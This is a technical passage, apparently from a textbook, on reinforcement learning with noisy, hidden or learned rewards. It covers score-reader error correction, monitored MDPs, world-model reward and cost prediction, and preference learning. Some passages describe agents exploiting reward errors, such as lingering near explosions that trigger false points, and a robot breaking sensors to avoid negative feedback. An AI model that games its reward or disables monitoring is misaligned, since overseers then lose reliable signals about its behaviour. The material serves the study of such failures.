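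A false alarm from that detector also harms learning, because the learning rule counts no reward after the end of a game. Keen Technologies warns that switching an agent to another game in the middle of play causes a related problem, because the learning algorithm treats the switch as a death with no visible cause. Keen's remedy is a separate "truncation" signal, which marks that the recording stopped but the game did not.

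### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates of the score readings are known, a program can adjust the rewards so that they are right on average, instead of trying to filter out individual mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) derives this correction and tests it on Atari games.

They describe the errors with a confusion matrix C. Its entry in row j and column k is the probability of observing reward Rₖ when the true reward is Rⱼ. With only two possible rewards, r₊ and r₋, two numbers are enough: e₊ is the chance of observing r₋ when the truth is r₊, and e₋ is the chance of the opposite mistake. The program replaces each observed reward as follows:

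- observed r₊: r̂₊ = ((1 − e₋)r₊ − e₊r₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)
- observed r₋: r̂₋ = ((1 − e₊)r₋ − e₋r₊) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the true reward is r₊. The agent then receives r̂₊ with probability 1 − e₊ and r̂₋ with probability e₊. In the average, the terms with r₋ cancel, which leaves

r₊ × ((1 − e₊)(1 − e₋) − e₊e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋) = r₊,

because the numerator multiplies out to 1 − e₊ − e₋. The same steps work for r₋, so the corrected reward is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true reward.

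For example, if the true reward is 1 or 0, and the reader misses 20% of points and reports a false point 10% of the time when nothing happened, an observed 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and an observed 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. When the player scores, the average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. When nothing happens, it is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

Without the correction, the average reward would be 0.8 for a step with a real point and 0.1 for a step without one. Scoring would still give more reward, but an agent could also collect reward by making the game last longer.

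With more than two rewards, the inverse of the matrix gives the corrected values, R̂ = C⁻¹R, where R lists the true reward values. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as one value. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the model so that observed rewards remain continuous. It also points out that such errors can change which policy looks best. If a score reader misses 95% of 10-point rewards and always catches 1-point rewards, the larger reward averages 0.5 points and the agent learns to prefer the smaller one.

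### The Atari results

Wang and colleagues took the clipped engine reward, flipped it at random, and trained agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. They compared uncorrected rewards with rewards corrected in two ways, from the known error rates and from rates estimated during training. The average scores at a noise level of 30% were:

| Game | Uncorrected | Corrected, rates known | Corrected, rates estimated |
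|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

Correction with known rates helped in all five games. With estimated rates, it helped a lot in two games and somewhat in Ms. Pac-Man, made no difference in Phoenix and lowered the score in Seaquest. The paper's abstract gives an improvement of 80.8% for estimated rates at this noise level. That figure matches the increase in the sum of the raw scores, so high-scoring games dominate it, and Carnival alone accounts for 70% of the gain. At 10% noise, the known-rate correction lowered the score in Alien from 1,835 to 1,737. Each average comes from three training runs, so a difference this small may be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out agents trained on the true reward, so it doesn't show how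 much of the lost performance the correction recovers.

At 70% noise in Seaquest, the uncorrected agent scored 0, while the agent corrected with known error rates scored 493. The uncorrected agent probably learned to avoid scoring, because if both error rates are 0.7, the average reward is 0.7 for an empty step and only 0.3 for a real point. The correction divides by 1 − e₊ − e₋, which is now −0.4, and dividing by a negative number makes the reward for a real point higher again.

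To estimate the error rates, the program collects repeated rewards for the same situation and action, takes the most common value as the true one, and counts how often the others occur. Exact repeats are rare in Atari images, so Wang and colleagues treated 32 adjacent frames as one state. The true reward must be the same each time, or real variation looks like error. The method should also fail when most observations are wrong, because the most common value may then be wrong too. Yet at 70% noise, rewards corrected with the estimated rates beat uncorrected rewards in all five games, which is hard to explain from the procedure the paper describes.

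### When the correction fails

A correction that is right on average can still make learning slower. As e₊ + e₋ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the corrected rewards grow in magnitude. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and both error rates are 0.45, the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the number of samples, which grows with 1/(1 − e₊ − e₋)². This factor is about 6 when both rates are 0.3, and 100 when both are 0.45. If the rates add up to 1, the observed reward carries no information about the true one.

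The correction changes little for the score reader with a 0.1% error rate per digit. Each misreading produces one false increase and one false decrease, so with clipping, a step with no score change gets a reward of +1 about 0.6% of the time and −1 equally often, which averages to zero. A real +1 becomes −1 about 0.6% of the time, for an average of 0.988, so the correction just multiplies every reward by about 1.012. These errors hurt learning by adding variance, which filters reduce more effectively. The correction is more useful if the program discards negative differences, because false increases then have no matching decreases.

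The two false rewards from one misreading also don't fit the model exactly. Wang and colleagues draw each error independently, but a false +80,000 is almost certain to be followed by a false −80,000.

The most serious failure occurs when the error rate depends on what is happening in the game. Suppose a game has two areas, and the player spends half the time in each. The reader makes no mistakes in the quiet area, but explosions near the score in the other area cause it to report a false point on 20% of steps where no point was scored. The average error rates over whole games are e₋ = 0.1 and e₊ = 0, so the corrected reward is 1 for an observed point and −0.11 for an observed zero.

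An agent that does nothing useful in the quiet area now gets −0.11 per step. In the area with explosions, it gets 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.11, or about +0.11. The average over the two areas is zero, in line with the theory, but the agent can raise its reward by staying near the explosions. The correction also widened the gap between the areas from 0.20 to 0.22. A later chapter covers policies that seek out such errors.

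Wang and colleagues propose a separate confusion matrix for each state, which in principle would make the average reward correct in every state. But the program would need many readings from each kind of situation and some way to tell which kind it is in. And if a particular explosion always makes a 0 read as an 8, repeated readings will all contain the same error, so a majority vote won't correct it.

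### When the score is hidden

Yars' Revenge, Berzerk and Q*bert sometimes hide or replace the score. The reward for such a step is missing, not zero. Recording it as zero would imply that the action earned nothing, when there is no evidence either way.

What the agent learns depends on how the program fills the gap. If it reports a score of 0 when it finds no digits, the agent loses its whole score and gets it back when the display returns. If it repeats the last reading, the agent gets zero reward until the display returns, then all the points it earned in the meantime at once. The delay does little harm over a few steps. But over a level that lasts a minute, or 900 decisions, 5,000 points earned at the start and credited at the end have a discounted value of about 0.6.

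The program can treat a short gap between score readings as one long step. If the score rises by 50 over k decisions, the target is 50 + γᵏ times the estimated value of the situation afterwards. This target can be computed without knowing when the points arrived, but it doesn't show which of the k actions earned them.

### Monitored Markov Decision Processes

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent receives a reward after every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to cases where the environment produces a reward but the agent may not see it.

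Their model has two parts. The environment has a state, responds to actions and produces the true reward rᵉ. The monitor is a separate process that determines what the agent sees of that reward. It has its own state and its own actions, and a reward rᵐ that is often a cost, for example for running a sensor. At each step the agent sees both states and chooses an action for each part. In place of rᵉ it receives a proxy reward, which is either a number or the symbol ⊥, meaning "unobserved". Its aim is still to maximise the discounted sum of the true rewards,

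Σ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ),

including the ones it never sees.

Parisi and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that gets feedback from its owner and from sensors in the home. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, it receives ⊥, but the spill is as bad as if the owner had been watching. The robot shouldn't conclude that everything is permitted when nobody is there, or that it should break sensors to avoid negative feedback. It may do well to try unfamiliar actions when the owner is home.

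In Atari, the game is the environment, and the camera and score reader form the monitor. In Q*bert, the score is hidden while the player is at the top of the pyramid, so the reward is ⊥. When the score reappears, the change since the last reading gives the sum of the hidden rewards. The model cannot represent this sum, because the proxy at each step depends only on that step's reward.

Algorithms for these problems usually assume a truthful monitor, one that gives either the true reward or ⊥. A score reader that returns a digit for every smudge breaks this assumption, but rejecting doubtful images brings it closer to being truthful.

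### Exploring when rewards are hidden

Many learning algorithms explore by optimism. They start with a high estimate of the reward for an untried action, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is smaller than expected. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) explains that this can fail when the agent can't fully observe the results of its actions. If an action returns only ⊥, the estimate stays high and the agent may keep repeating the action. The paper replaces optimism with an exploration method based on the successor representation, a prediction of how often the agent will visit each state in future. It proves that the method converges to the best policy even when rewards are not always observable.

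That guarantee requires that the agent can observe each reward in at least some circumstances. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi et al., 2025) calls such problems solvable. If even one reward is never observable, the problem is unsolvable, because no amount of experience can show whether the action that earns it is the best or the worst. For unsolvable problems, the paper aims for the policy that would be best if every never-observable reward had the lowest possible value. An agent choosing between gold bars and a door it can never see behind takes the gold, even if there is treasure behind the door.

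Too much pessimism would stop the agent from looking for rewards that it could observe with more effort. Their algorithm therefore alternates between two kinds of episode. In an "optimize" episode, it assumes the worst about rewards it has never seen. In an "observe" episode, it gets a bonus for going where it might see one. The bonus depends on an upper estimate of the chance of success, which after n failed attempts is

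1 − e^(−β/n),

where β is a constant that sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 5, the estimate is 99% after one failure, 39% after ten and 5% after a hundred. In practice the number of "observe" episodes grows only with the logarithm of the total, so the agent spends less and less of its time looking.

One test was a small grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some cells also worth −10 whose reward was never shown. A button switched the monitor on, which brought a penalty of 0.2 per step. The algorithm learned to reach the treasure, avoid the cells with hidden penalties and switch the monitor off, even when the monitor revealed rewards only 5% of the time. When Kazemipour and colleagues gave it a correct model of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps on average.

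It did better than the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* on 43 of 48 test problems and about equally well on the other five. Part of its advantage on the grid with hidden cells arose because the older algorithm started with random guesses about rewards and never corrected those for the hidden cells. Kazemipour and colleagues note that with pessimistic starting values, the older algorithm would eventually learn the right policy there too.

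The designer also has to set the lowest possible reward, which the agent assigns to a hidden reward when it gives up searching for it. In a game without negative rewards, this value is 0, so the agent still treats the hidden reward as zero, but only after a search. If the designer uses the clipped range from −1 to +1 without checking whether the game has negative rewards, the agent will avoid actions whose points it can't see.

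### From tables to images

The algorithm just described counts how often the agent has taken each action in each state, which works on a small grid but not with screen images, which rarely repeat. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists what a table of learned rewards needs for its guarantees: states and actions that can be counted, repeated visits to every combination of environment and monitor state, some chance of observing every reward, and a truthful monitor. Reading a score from the screen can violate all four conditions, because there are too many images to visit each one repeatedly, Yar's Revenge hides the rewards of a whole level, and score readers make mistakes.

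A neural network can estimate a hidden reward from similar situations where the reward was visible. In Q*bert, it could learn that a cube changing colour comes with points, and use this to estimate the hidden reward when the player is at the top. But the network may overgeneralize, extending a pattern to situations where it doesn't hold. For example, a game might give points for shooting robots and, only on levels with a hidden score, deduct points for shooting hostages. A network trained on the levels with a visible score might then predict a reward for every shot.

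In a 2026 version of the same work, Mohammedalamen and co-authors define overgeneralization formally and adapt an algorithm that accounts for uncertainty in the predicted reward. They report that their agents learn to act cautiously where rewards are unobservable. In the hypothetical game, such an agent would not shoot on the hidden levels, unless its reward model made a wrong prediction about the hostages with high confidence. It might also fail to shoot some robots and lose the points for them.

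## Training a network to predict reward and cost from frames

Unlike a score reader, a reward model doesn't need digits on the screen. The usual way to train one is supervised learning. A program records the screen images, action and engine reward for each step of a long stretch of play, then adjusts a network until its output matches the recorded rewards, which serve as the labels.

### A network that predicts the next frame and reward

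In *A Deep Learning Approach for Joint Video Frame and Reward Prediction* (2017), Leibfried, Kushman and Hofmann added a reward output to a network that Oh and colleagues had built in 2015 to predict the next frame of a game. They trained the new network on five Atari games.

The network receives the last four frames, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels as in DQN. Convolutional layers, called the encoder, compress them into a list of numbers, the feature vector. The network then converts the action into a vector of the same length and multiplies the two vectors element by element, so an action can strengthen some features and switch others off. For example, if the features are (2, 5, 1) and "fire" becomes (1, 0, 3), the product is (2, 0, 3).

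From this product, one set of layers generates the next frame. Another layer computes three numbers u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the clipped rewards −1, 0 and +1, and a softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(uₖ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + exp(u₃))

Training minimises the errors in the frame and the reward together. Apart from averaging constants, the loss for one step is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (−ln p[r]),

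where x is the real next frame, x̂ is the predicted one, and p[r] is the probability that the network gave to the reward that occurred. If it gave +1 a probability of 0.7 and the player scored, the reward part of the loss is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If it gave +1 only 0.01, that part is 4.6. The constant λ sets the weight of the reward. Leibfried and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 100 on Ms. Pac-Man and settled on 1.

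To predict further ahead, the network takes its own predicted frame as input, together with the next recorded action. Training began with single steps, then used sequences of three and later five steps, which gave the network practice predicting from its own imperfect frames. The recordings came from trained DQN agents and contained about 500,000 frames per game.

### Results in five games

For the test, the network received four real frames from a new recording, and after that only the agent's actions. Leibfried and colleagues compared the sum of the predicted rewards with the true total for 1,000 stretches of play per game. One step covers four game frames, because DQN acts on every fourth frame.

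| Game | Steps ahead | Playing time | Total exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 51 | 3.4 seconds | about 80% |
| Q*bert | 51 | 3.4 seconds | about 60% |
| Seaquest | 26 | 1.7 seconds | about 40% |

Seaquest gave the worst results of the five games, which also included Ms. Pac-Man and Space Invaders. The network can get the total reward right even when its timing is wrong. In one Seaquest example, it predicted a reward one step off from when it occurred, an error that disappears from the total once both steps are counted.

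The network did much better than a baseline that draws rewards at random with the right overall frequency. But when rewards are rare, a program that always predicts zero is harder to beat. If a player scores on 1% of steps, independently, always predicting zero gives the right total over 26 steps 77% of the time, compared with 63% for drawing at random. The percentages in the table are therefore hard to compare between games without knowing how often players score in each one.

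Most of the errors were underestimates. Leibfried and colleagues trace them to objects that enter the scene at random, such as the submarines and divers in Seaquest. The recorded agent aimed at a submarine that appeared in the real game, but in the predicted frames the submarine is missing or somewhere else, so the same shot hits nothing and the network predicts no reward.

The networks also made errors in the other direction. In Freeway, the player crosses a busy road and gets a point at the far side. One of three training runs produced a network that missed a collision with a car. The real player was thrown back, but the predicted player carried on and collected a series of rewards too early.

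Leibfried and colleagues also tested whether the reward output could use features learned only for predicting frames. They trained the frame part of the network on its own and let the reward part use its features without changing them. This did worse than joint training in every game except Seaquest, although they ran the comparison only once per game. Features trained only to predict frames may leave out a small detail that decides the reward, because it adds almost nothing to the error in the predicted frame. Two separate networks did as well as the joint one but needed more parameters.

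### Forecasting a reward and reading one

This network never receives the frame that follows the action. It has to forecast the reward from what came before:

p(rₜ | xₜ₋₃, …, xₜ, aₜ)

A network that also receives the next frame has an easier task:

p(rₜ | xₜ, xₜ₊₁)

The network can compare the score digits between frames, and the change in score gives the reward no matter how unpredictable the submarines were. Even if the digits are too small to recognise, the network may detect that some of them changed, which is enough to determine the clipped reward in a game whose score only rises.

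Suppose a shot has a 40% chance of hitting. The best possible forecast is an expected reward of 0.4, while a network whose input shows the result can output 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. The forecast isn't necessarily worse for learning a policy, because DQN's estimates depend on average rewards. Predicting 0.4 for every shot gives the same average as predicting 1 for two shots in five and 0 for the rest, with less noise.

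A forecast learned from one agent's play can become inaccurate when the policy changes, because it reflects how often that agent's shots hit. If a new agent fires from further away, its shots hit less often, and the network may have no recordings from which to learn this. A rise in the printed score, however, indicates points regardless of which agent is playing.

### What probes find about the score

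A network can compare scores only if its features preserve them. Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, measured how much information about the game several kinds of network retain. To get the true values, they used commented listings of the games' code to work out which memory bytes hold important variables in 22 games, and published the result as the Atari Annotated RAM Interface. For Ms. Pac-Man, its labels include the positions of the player and the ghosts, the lives left and the score.

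In their test, called a linear probe, they freeze a trained network, feed it frames, and train a linear classifier to predict one variable from the network's features. If the classifier succeeds, the features contain the variable in a form that is easy to use. Each variable is one byte, so the classifier chooses among 256 values. Its F1 score combines how often it is right when it predicts a value with the share of that value's occurrences it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1.

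The table gives the average F1 for the category of scores, clocks, lives and other displays. Anand and colleagues used frames from random play and from an agent trained with PPO.

| Source of the features | Random play | Trained agent's play |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common value) | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Untrained network | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Predicting the next frame | 0.76 | 0.71 |
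| Contrastive predictive coding | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| ST-DIM | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Training on the labels themselves | 0.91 | 0.90 |

A variational autoencoder compresses an image and reconstructs it. Contrastive predictive coding and Anand and colleagues' ST-DIM instead learn to distinguish frames that follow each other from frames that don't. A running clock or a rising score helps them do this. In Boxing, ST-DIM reached 0.88 for the player's score but only 0.37 to 0.56 for the boxers' positions. The network that predicted the next frame reached 0.32 for the score. Digits take up few pixels, so getting them wrong added little to its prediction error.

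Anand and colleagues also probed the features of the PPO agents. The probes averaged 0.27 across all variables, below the 0.38 for an untrained network. They call this result preliminary, and it covers much more than the game score. It does fit with how such agents learn, since the engine delivers the reward separately and the agent doesn't need to represent the score shown on the screen.

The probes are weaker evidence about reading scores than their high figures suggest. A classifier with one output for each byte value can't learn to recognise a value that never occurs in its training data, and a random player doesn't reach high scores. Each label is a byte's current value, while a reward model needs the change in that value. The networks also received the full 210 by 160 picture, and the project's instructions, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *agopal42/atari-representation-learning*, warn that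 probing won't be accurate on shrunken frames.

### Policies trained on predicted rewards

Leibfried and colleagues proposed training a policy on their predictions as a next step, but didn't do it themselves. A similar network that Fu and Hsu had used for planning in 2016 performed worse than DQN, however, because its errors accumulated. A network that predicts how an environment responds to actions is now usually called a world model. If it also predicts rewards, an agent can train on its predictions without running the game.

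In 2019, Kaiser and colleagues introduced SimPLe, which trained a video model of Atari games to predict the next frame and the reward from four frames and an action, and trained a policy on the model's output. SimPLe used only 100,000 agent steps in the real game, about two hours of play. That limit became the basis of a standard test called Atari 100k.

The Dreamer family of agents avoids generating pictures during practice. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced DreamerV2, describes a model whose state has two parts. The recurrent part hₜ carries a summary of the past forward, and zₜ describes the present moment:

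- hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)
- with the current image: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)
- without the image: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)
- reward: r̂ₜ ~ p(r̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward that arrives with image xₜ, after the action aₜ₋₁. While the world model is being trained, zₜ includes information from that image and hₜ can include the previous score, so the reward output can determine the reward from them. While the policy is being trained, there is no image, so the model forecasts ẑₜ and the reward output predicts the reward from this forecast. If the model wrongly forecasts a hit, even an accurate reward output will return a point.

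DreamerV3 has the same arrangement, as the equations in *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) show. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023, revised in *Nature* in 2025) introduced DreamerV3, which was meant to handle very different tasks with one set of training parameters. It remains a common reference point for Atari, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes it as competitive on Atari 100k and able to scale to the full set of games.

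In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft entirely from recordings. Dreamer 4's reward output uses the images so far to predict the current reward and the rewards for the next several steps.

| System | Input to the reward output | While the model learns | While the policy practises |
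|---|---|---|---|
| Leibfried and colleagues | Four earlier frames and the action | Forecasts | No policy trained |
| SimPLe | Four earlier frames and the action | Forecasts | Forecasts |
| DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 | Summary of the past and the current image | Reads | Reads from a forecast state |
| Dreamer 4 | Past and current images | Reads the current reward, forecasts later ones | Does the same with generated images in compressed form |

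### The reward output and its loss

The three-way output in the network of Leibfried and colleagues works only for clipped rewards. DreamerV3 deals with large differences in scale by compressing rewards with a function called symlog:

symlog(r) = sign(r) · ln(|r| + 1)

Symlog turns 10 points into about 2.4 and 5,000 into about 8.5, and its inverse, symexp, recovers the original points. Unlike clipping, symlog preserves which reward is larger. It compresses positive and negative rewards in the same way.

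DreamerV3, as described in 2023, trains its reward output with squared error on the symlog-compressed reward. This mispredicts the average reward when the reward is uncertain. If an action earns 0 or 100 points with equal probability, the squared error is smallest at the average of symlog(0) and symlog(100), about 2.31. Symexp turns this back into about 9 points, though the true average is 50.

Hafner and colleagues describe a different output called symexp two-hot, which they credit to DreamerV3. The network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of reward values, or bins, spaced more widely as they get larger. With a coarse list of 0, 1.7, 6.4 and 19.1, a reward of 10 falls between the last two. The training target gives 6.4 a weight of 0.72 and 19.1 a weight of 0.28, so the weighted average is 10. Training uses the same −ln p loss as before, applied to these weights. For the uncertain reward,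 the network can put half its probability on 0 and half around 100, and the average is 50.

A reproduction of Dreamer 4 in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses 255 bins from −10 to 10 on the symlog scale, enough for rewards of up to about 22,000 points. In this reproduction, image reconstruction over 200 tasks was practically the same whether or not the reward loss could alter the world model, at 35.68 and 35.67 decibels. Leibfried and colleagues had found that such joint training improves reward prediction.

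A predicted reward then takes the place that the engine reward has in DQN's target. Dreamer 4 computes a return for each imagined step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁)

The reward output supplies rₜ, and a separate output supplies vₜ, the estimated value of what follows. cₜ is 0 at the end of an episode and 1 otherwise. Here λ sets how much weight the imagined future gets relative to the value estimate. Any error in the predicted reward directly affects what the policy learns, and a later chapter covers policies that exploit such errors.

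### Rare rewards

If a reward occurs on one step in a thousand, a network that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. Leibfried and colleagues saw a similar effect in Space Invaders, where the reward loss was lower than in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man even though the predicted frames were worse. They suggest the loss was probably lower because Space Invaders gives points less often.

Minecraft is much harder, because a human player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. Hafner and colleagues divided the work into 20 tasks, such as obtaining a particular item, each with a reward of 1 for success. They drew half of the training sequences at random and half from sequences in which the player completed a task.

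Oversampling gives the network more successes to learn from, but it also makes success appear more likely than it is. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of all sequences contain a success. In the mixture, the share is 50.5%. Given an image with no clue either way, the network should forecast success with a probability of 0.01, but training on the mixture teaches it to forecast about 0.5. This matters much less when the network only has to recognize success in an image, since an image of the finished tool shows that it has happened. Hafner and colleagues avoided a similar distortion in the world model by training its video prediction only on the random half, "to avoid optimistic generations".

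The full agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes and a diamond in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues describe it as the first agent to get diamonds without practising in the game. It did better than it had before practising in the world model, when it had only learned to copy recorded actions. Since the tests took place in the real game, the improvement is indirect evidence that the predicted rewards were good enough to learn from. The test results don't separate errors in the reward output from errors in the predicted images.

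### Predicting cost from images

For a cost model, the labels mark deaths or collisions instead of points. In Seaquest, a program could produce these labels by checking when the number of lives stored in memory drops. To count costs, the model only has to recognise a death after it happens. An agent that plans ahead also needs the cost of actions it hasn't taken, which a world model can provide by predicting the resulting state and estimating the cost from it.

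The limit d on total cost becomes a constraint on the policy π:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the expected return, and J_C is the same discounted sum for costs. In a model-based method, both come from imagined play. A common way to solve the problem is to attach a price λ to cost:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

While the cost is above the limit d, the algorithm raises λ. Suppose d is 2, one policy earns a reward of 20 with a cost of 10, and another earns 15 with a cost of 1. At λ = 0, the first policy has the higher value, 20 to 15. At λ = 1, the values are 20 − (10 − 2) = 12 and 15 − (1 − 2) = 16, so the safer policy has the higher value.

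LAMBDA (*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models*, 2022) added a cost constraint to the first Dreamer. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) built on DreamerV3 instead. Its world model predicts cost as well as reward, and the cost prediction has its own term in the loss, −ln C(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ). As with the reward, the prediction uses a state that includes the current image, so the network learns to read the cost from the image.

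One version of SafeDreamer trains a policy inside the world model, while another plans before every action. The planner generates 500 candidate sequences of 15 actions, excludes those whose predicted cost is too high, and uses the ones with the highest predicted reward to generate better candidates. If too few sequences are safe, it uses the ones with the lowest predicted cost instead. After six rounds, it takes one action and plans again.

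Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer mainly in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach targets or push objects without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with camera images, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost. Reporting reward and cost together is essential here, because a robot that never moves has no collisions. On two further tasks with images, Huang and colleagues compared it with ordinary DreamerV3:

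| Task | Agent | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | 763.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | 25.3 | 0.43 |

In Car-Racing, a step has a cost of 1 if any wheel skids, and avoiding skids reduced the reward by less than 2%. In FormulaOne, avoiding barriers and fences reduced it by 21%. DreamerV3 was not trained to keep costs low, so the comparison with it shows how much the constraint reduces reward, not a failure of DreamerV3.

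Small errors in predicted cost can make safe plans look unsafe. Huang and colleagues set the cost limit to 2 for tasks with images, because the model may predict a tiny cost even in a completely safe state. The planner averages the predicted cost over its 15 steps and scales it up to an episode of 1,000 steps, so an error of 0.001 per step becomes a cost of 1. With a limit of zero, every plan would look unsafe. An error of 0.003 would exceed even the limit of 2. For tasks with a short list of sensor readings instead of images, Huang and colleagues calculated the cost from the predicted readings and could set the limit to zero.

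SafeDreamer's published formula for long-run cost can also give too little weight to the rare outcomes that matter most for safety. It averages symlog bins before converting back to the original scale, so a 1% chance of a total cost of 100 gives an estimate of about 0.05, although the true average is 1. The low costs in the experiments suggest that this did little harm there, but it could matter in a task with rare, high-cost accidents.

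Huang and colleagues blame inaccurate models for earlier methods' failure to get close to zero cost. They also found that SafeDreamer's costs depended heavily on the size of the model's state and on how it learned to reconstruct images. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) points to a different weakness, the weight given to predicted cost. In its tests, weighting predicted cost equally with reward more than halved the cost incurred by an agent that had ignored it. In a continuous-control task, this fixed weight also met a tight cost limit that a learned λ missed. The paper suggests that the cost estimates were not the main obstacle, though it tested only one task per benchmark. The two findings are compatible, since even accurate cost predictions need to be weighted appropriately against reward.

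### Where the labels come from

All of these networks learn from rewards or costs that something else has already computed. Leibfried and colleagues used the game engine's reward. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer receive the true cost from the simulator after every action, and one version of SafeDreamer also uses the true cost of each episode to adjust λ. *SafeDojo* (2026), which applies the same kind of constraint to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that earlier model-based methods mostly rely on predefined costs, meaning that a designer had already decided what counts as unsafe and how to measure it.

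Dreamer 4 learns without access to the game, but its recordings include a log of events, which Hafner and colleagues turned into rewards. They also showed that the world model can learn mostly from video without recorded actions. With the players' actions for only 100 of 2,541 hours, it achieved 85% of the benefit of having all the actions on one measure of image accuracy and 100% on another. That experiment concerned actions rather than rewards. A Minecraft video shows what happens after a block breaks, but it has no label for the reward earned by breaking it.

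If a game shows its score on screen, a score reader could provide the labels, but the reward model would also learn the reader's systematic mistakes. For a task with no score, event log or simulator, the labels have to come from human judgment.

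## Learning a reward with the score covered or unmarked

People can judge how well a game is going without looking at the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used such judgments to train agents on the same seven Atari games on which Mnih and colleagues first tested DQN.

In theory, a network could work out the reward from the digits of the on-screen score alone. Christiano and colleagues wanted it to learn from what happens in the game, so they replaced the score with a black rectangle in all seven games. They also covered the count of enemy ships in Beam Rider and the speedometer in Enduro, a racing game. Both displays reveal progress almost as directly as a score does.

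They also withheld the signals that a life or a game had ended, because these reveal part of the task. The emulator still restarted each game, but the agent experienced one endless game.

### Comparing clips

The judgments came from contractors, who first played the game for five minutes. They then watched pairs of clips of the agent playing and chose the one in which "better things happen". Each clip lasted 25 agent steps, or 1.7 seconds. The contractors could also call a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the program discarded the pair. Their instructions were to judge only the events in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached.

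The reward model is a convolutional network that receives the last four frames and outputs one number, r̂. Nobody tells it the correct output for any frame. Instead, the program adds up the outputs over each clip to get totals R̂(A) and R̂(B), and turns these into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which works like the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If the outputs add up to 1.5 for clip A and 0.5 for clip B, the predicted probability that the contractor picks A is 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or about 0.73. The training loss is −ln of the probability the model gave to the contractor's choice, so it is 0.31 if the contractor picks A and 1.31 for B.

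A single comparison doesn't show which moment in a clip mattered. But if clips with an exploding enemy ship usually win, whatever else they contain, the model can lower its loss only by giving the explosion a higher reward.

Contractors also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which changes the probability to 0.9P + 0.05. The change matters most when P is near 0 or 1. If the totals differ by 10 and the contractor picks the lower one, the loss is 10 without this allowance and 3 with it, so a single mistake affects the model less.

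Comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding 0.05 to every output doesn't change the predicted choices, because both clips have the same length. In a game that ends, however, a constant bonus per step would favour staying alive, and a constant penalty would favour dying quickly. Withholding the end-of-game signal also avoids this problem, because the agent then learns as if the game never ended. With γ = 0.99, the extra 0.05 per step adds 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5 to every return, so the best policy stays the same.

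### Labelling while the agent learns

Training started with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. After that, the agent played and learned from the predicted rewards while the contractors compared clips of its recent play and the reward model trained on their answers. The labeling rate fell to about half the original rate after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that clips of the agent's current play made up enough of its training data.

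To choose which clips to show, the program trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the contractors the pairs for which the three models' predictions varied most. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

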